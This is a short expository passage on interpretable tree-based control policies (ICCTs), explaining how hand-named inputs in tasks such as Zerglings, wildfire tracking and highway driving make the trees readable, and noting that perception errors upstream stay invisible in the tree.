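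Silva and colleagues did much of this naming by hand. Their inputs for the Zerglings task, for example, include a unit's remaining health, the time before its weapon can fire again, and the distance to an enemy. The resulting trees are readable partly because some calculations are done outside them. In wildfire tracking, one input already flags the closer fire. A tree that tests one feature at a time would need many tests to work this out from the distances to the two fires.

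Readability also depends on what the input names refer to. In the ring-road tasks, the ICCTs receive the position and speed of every vehicle. A test on the speed of vehicle 9 is easy to evaluate, but its meaning depends on where vehicle 9 is. The inputs for Interstate 94 instead describe the nearest cars ahead and behind in each lane, relative to the car the policy controls. A driver would recognize the distance to the car ahead in the left lane as a reason for a decision.

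In a real vehicle, a vision system would have to supply that distance. If it misses a car, the tree will apply a clear rule to a wrong distance, and nothing in the tree will show the mistake.
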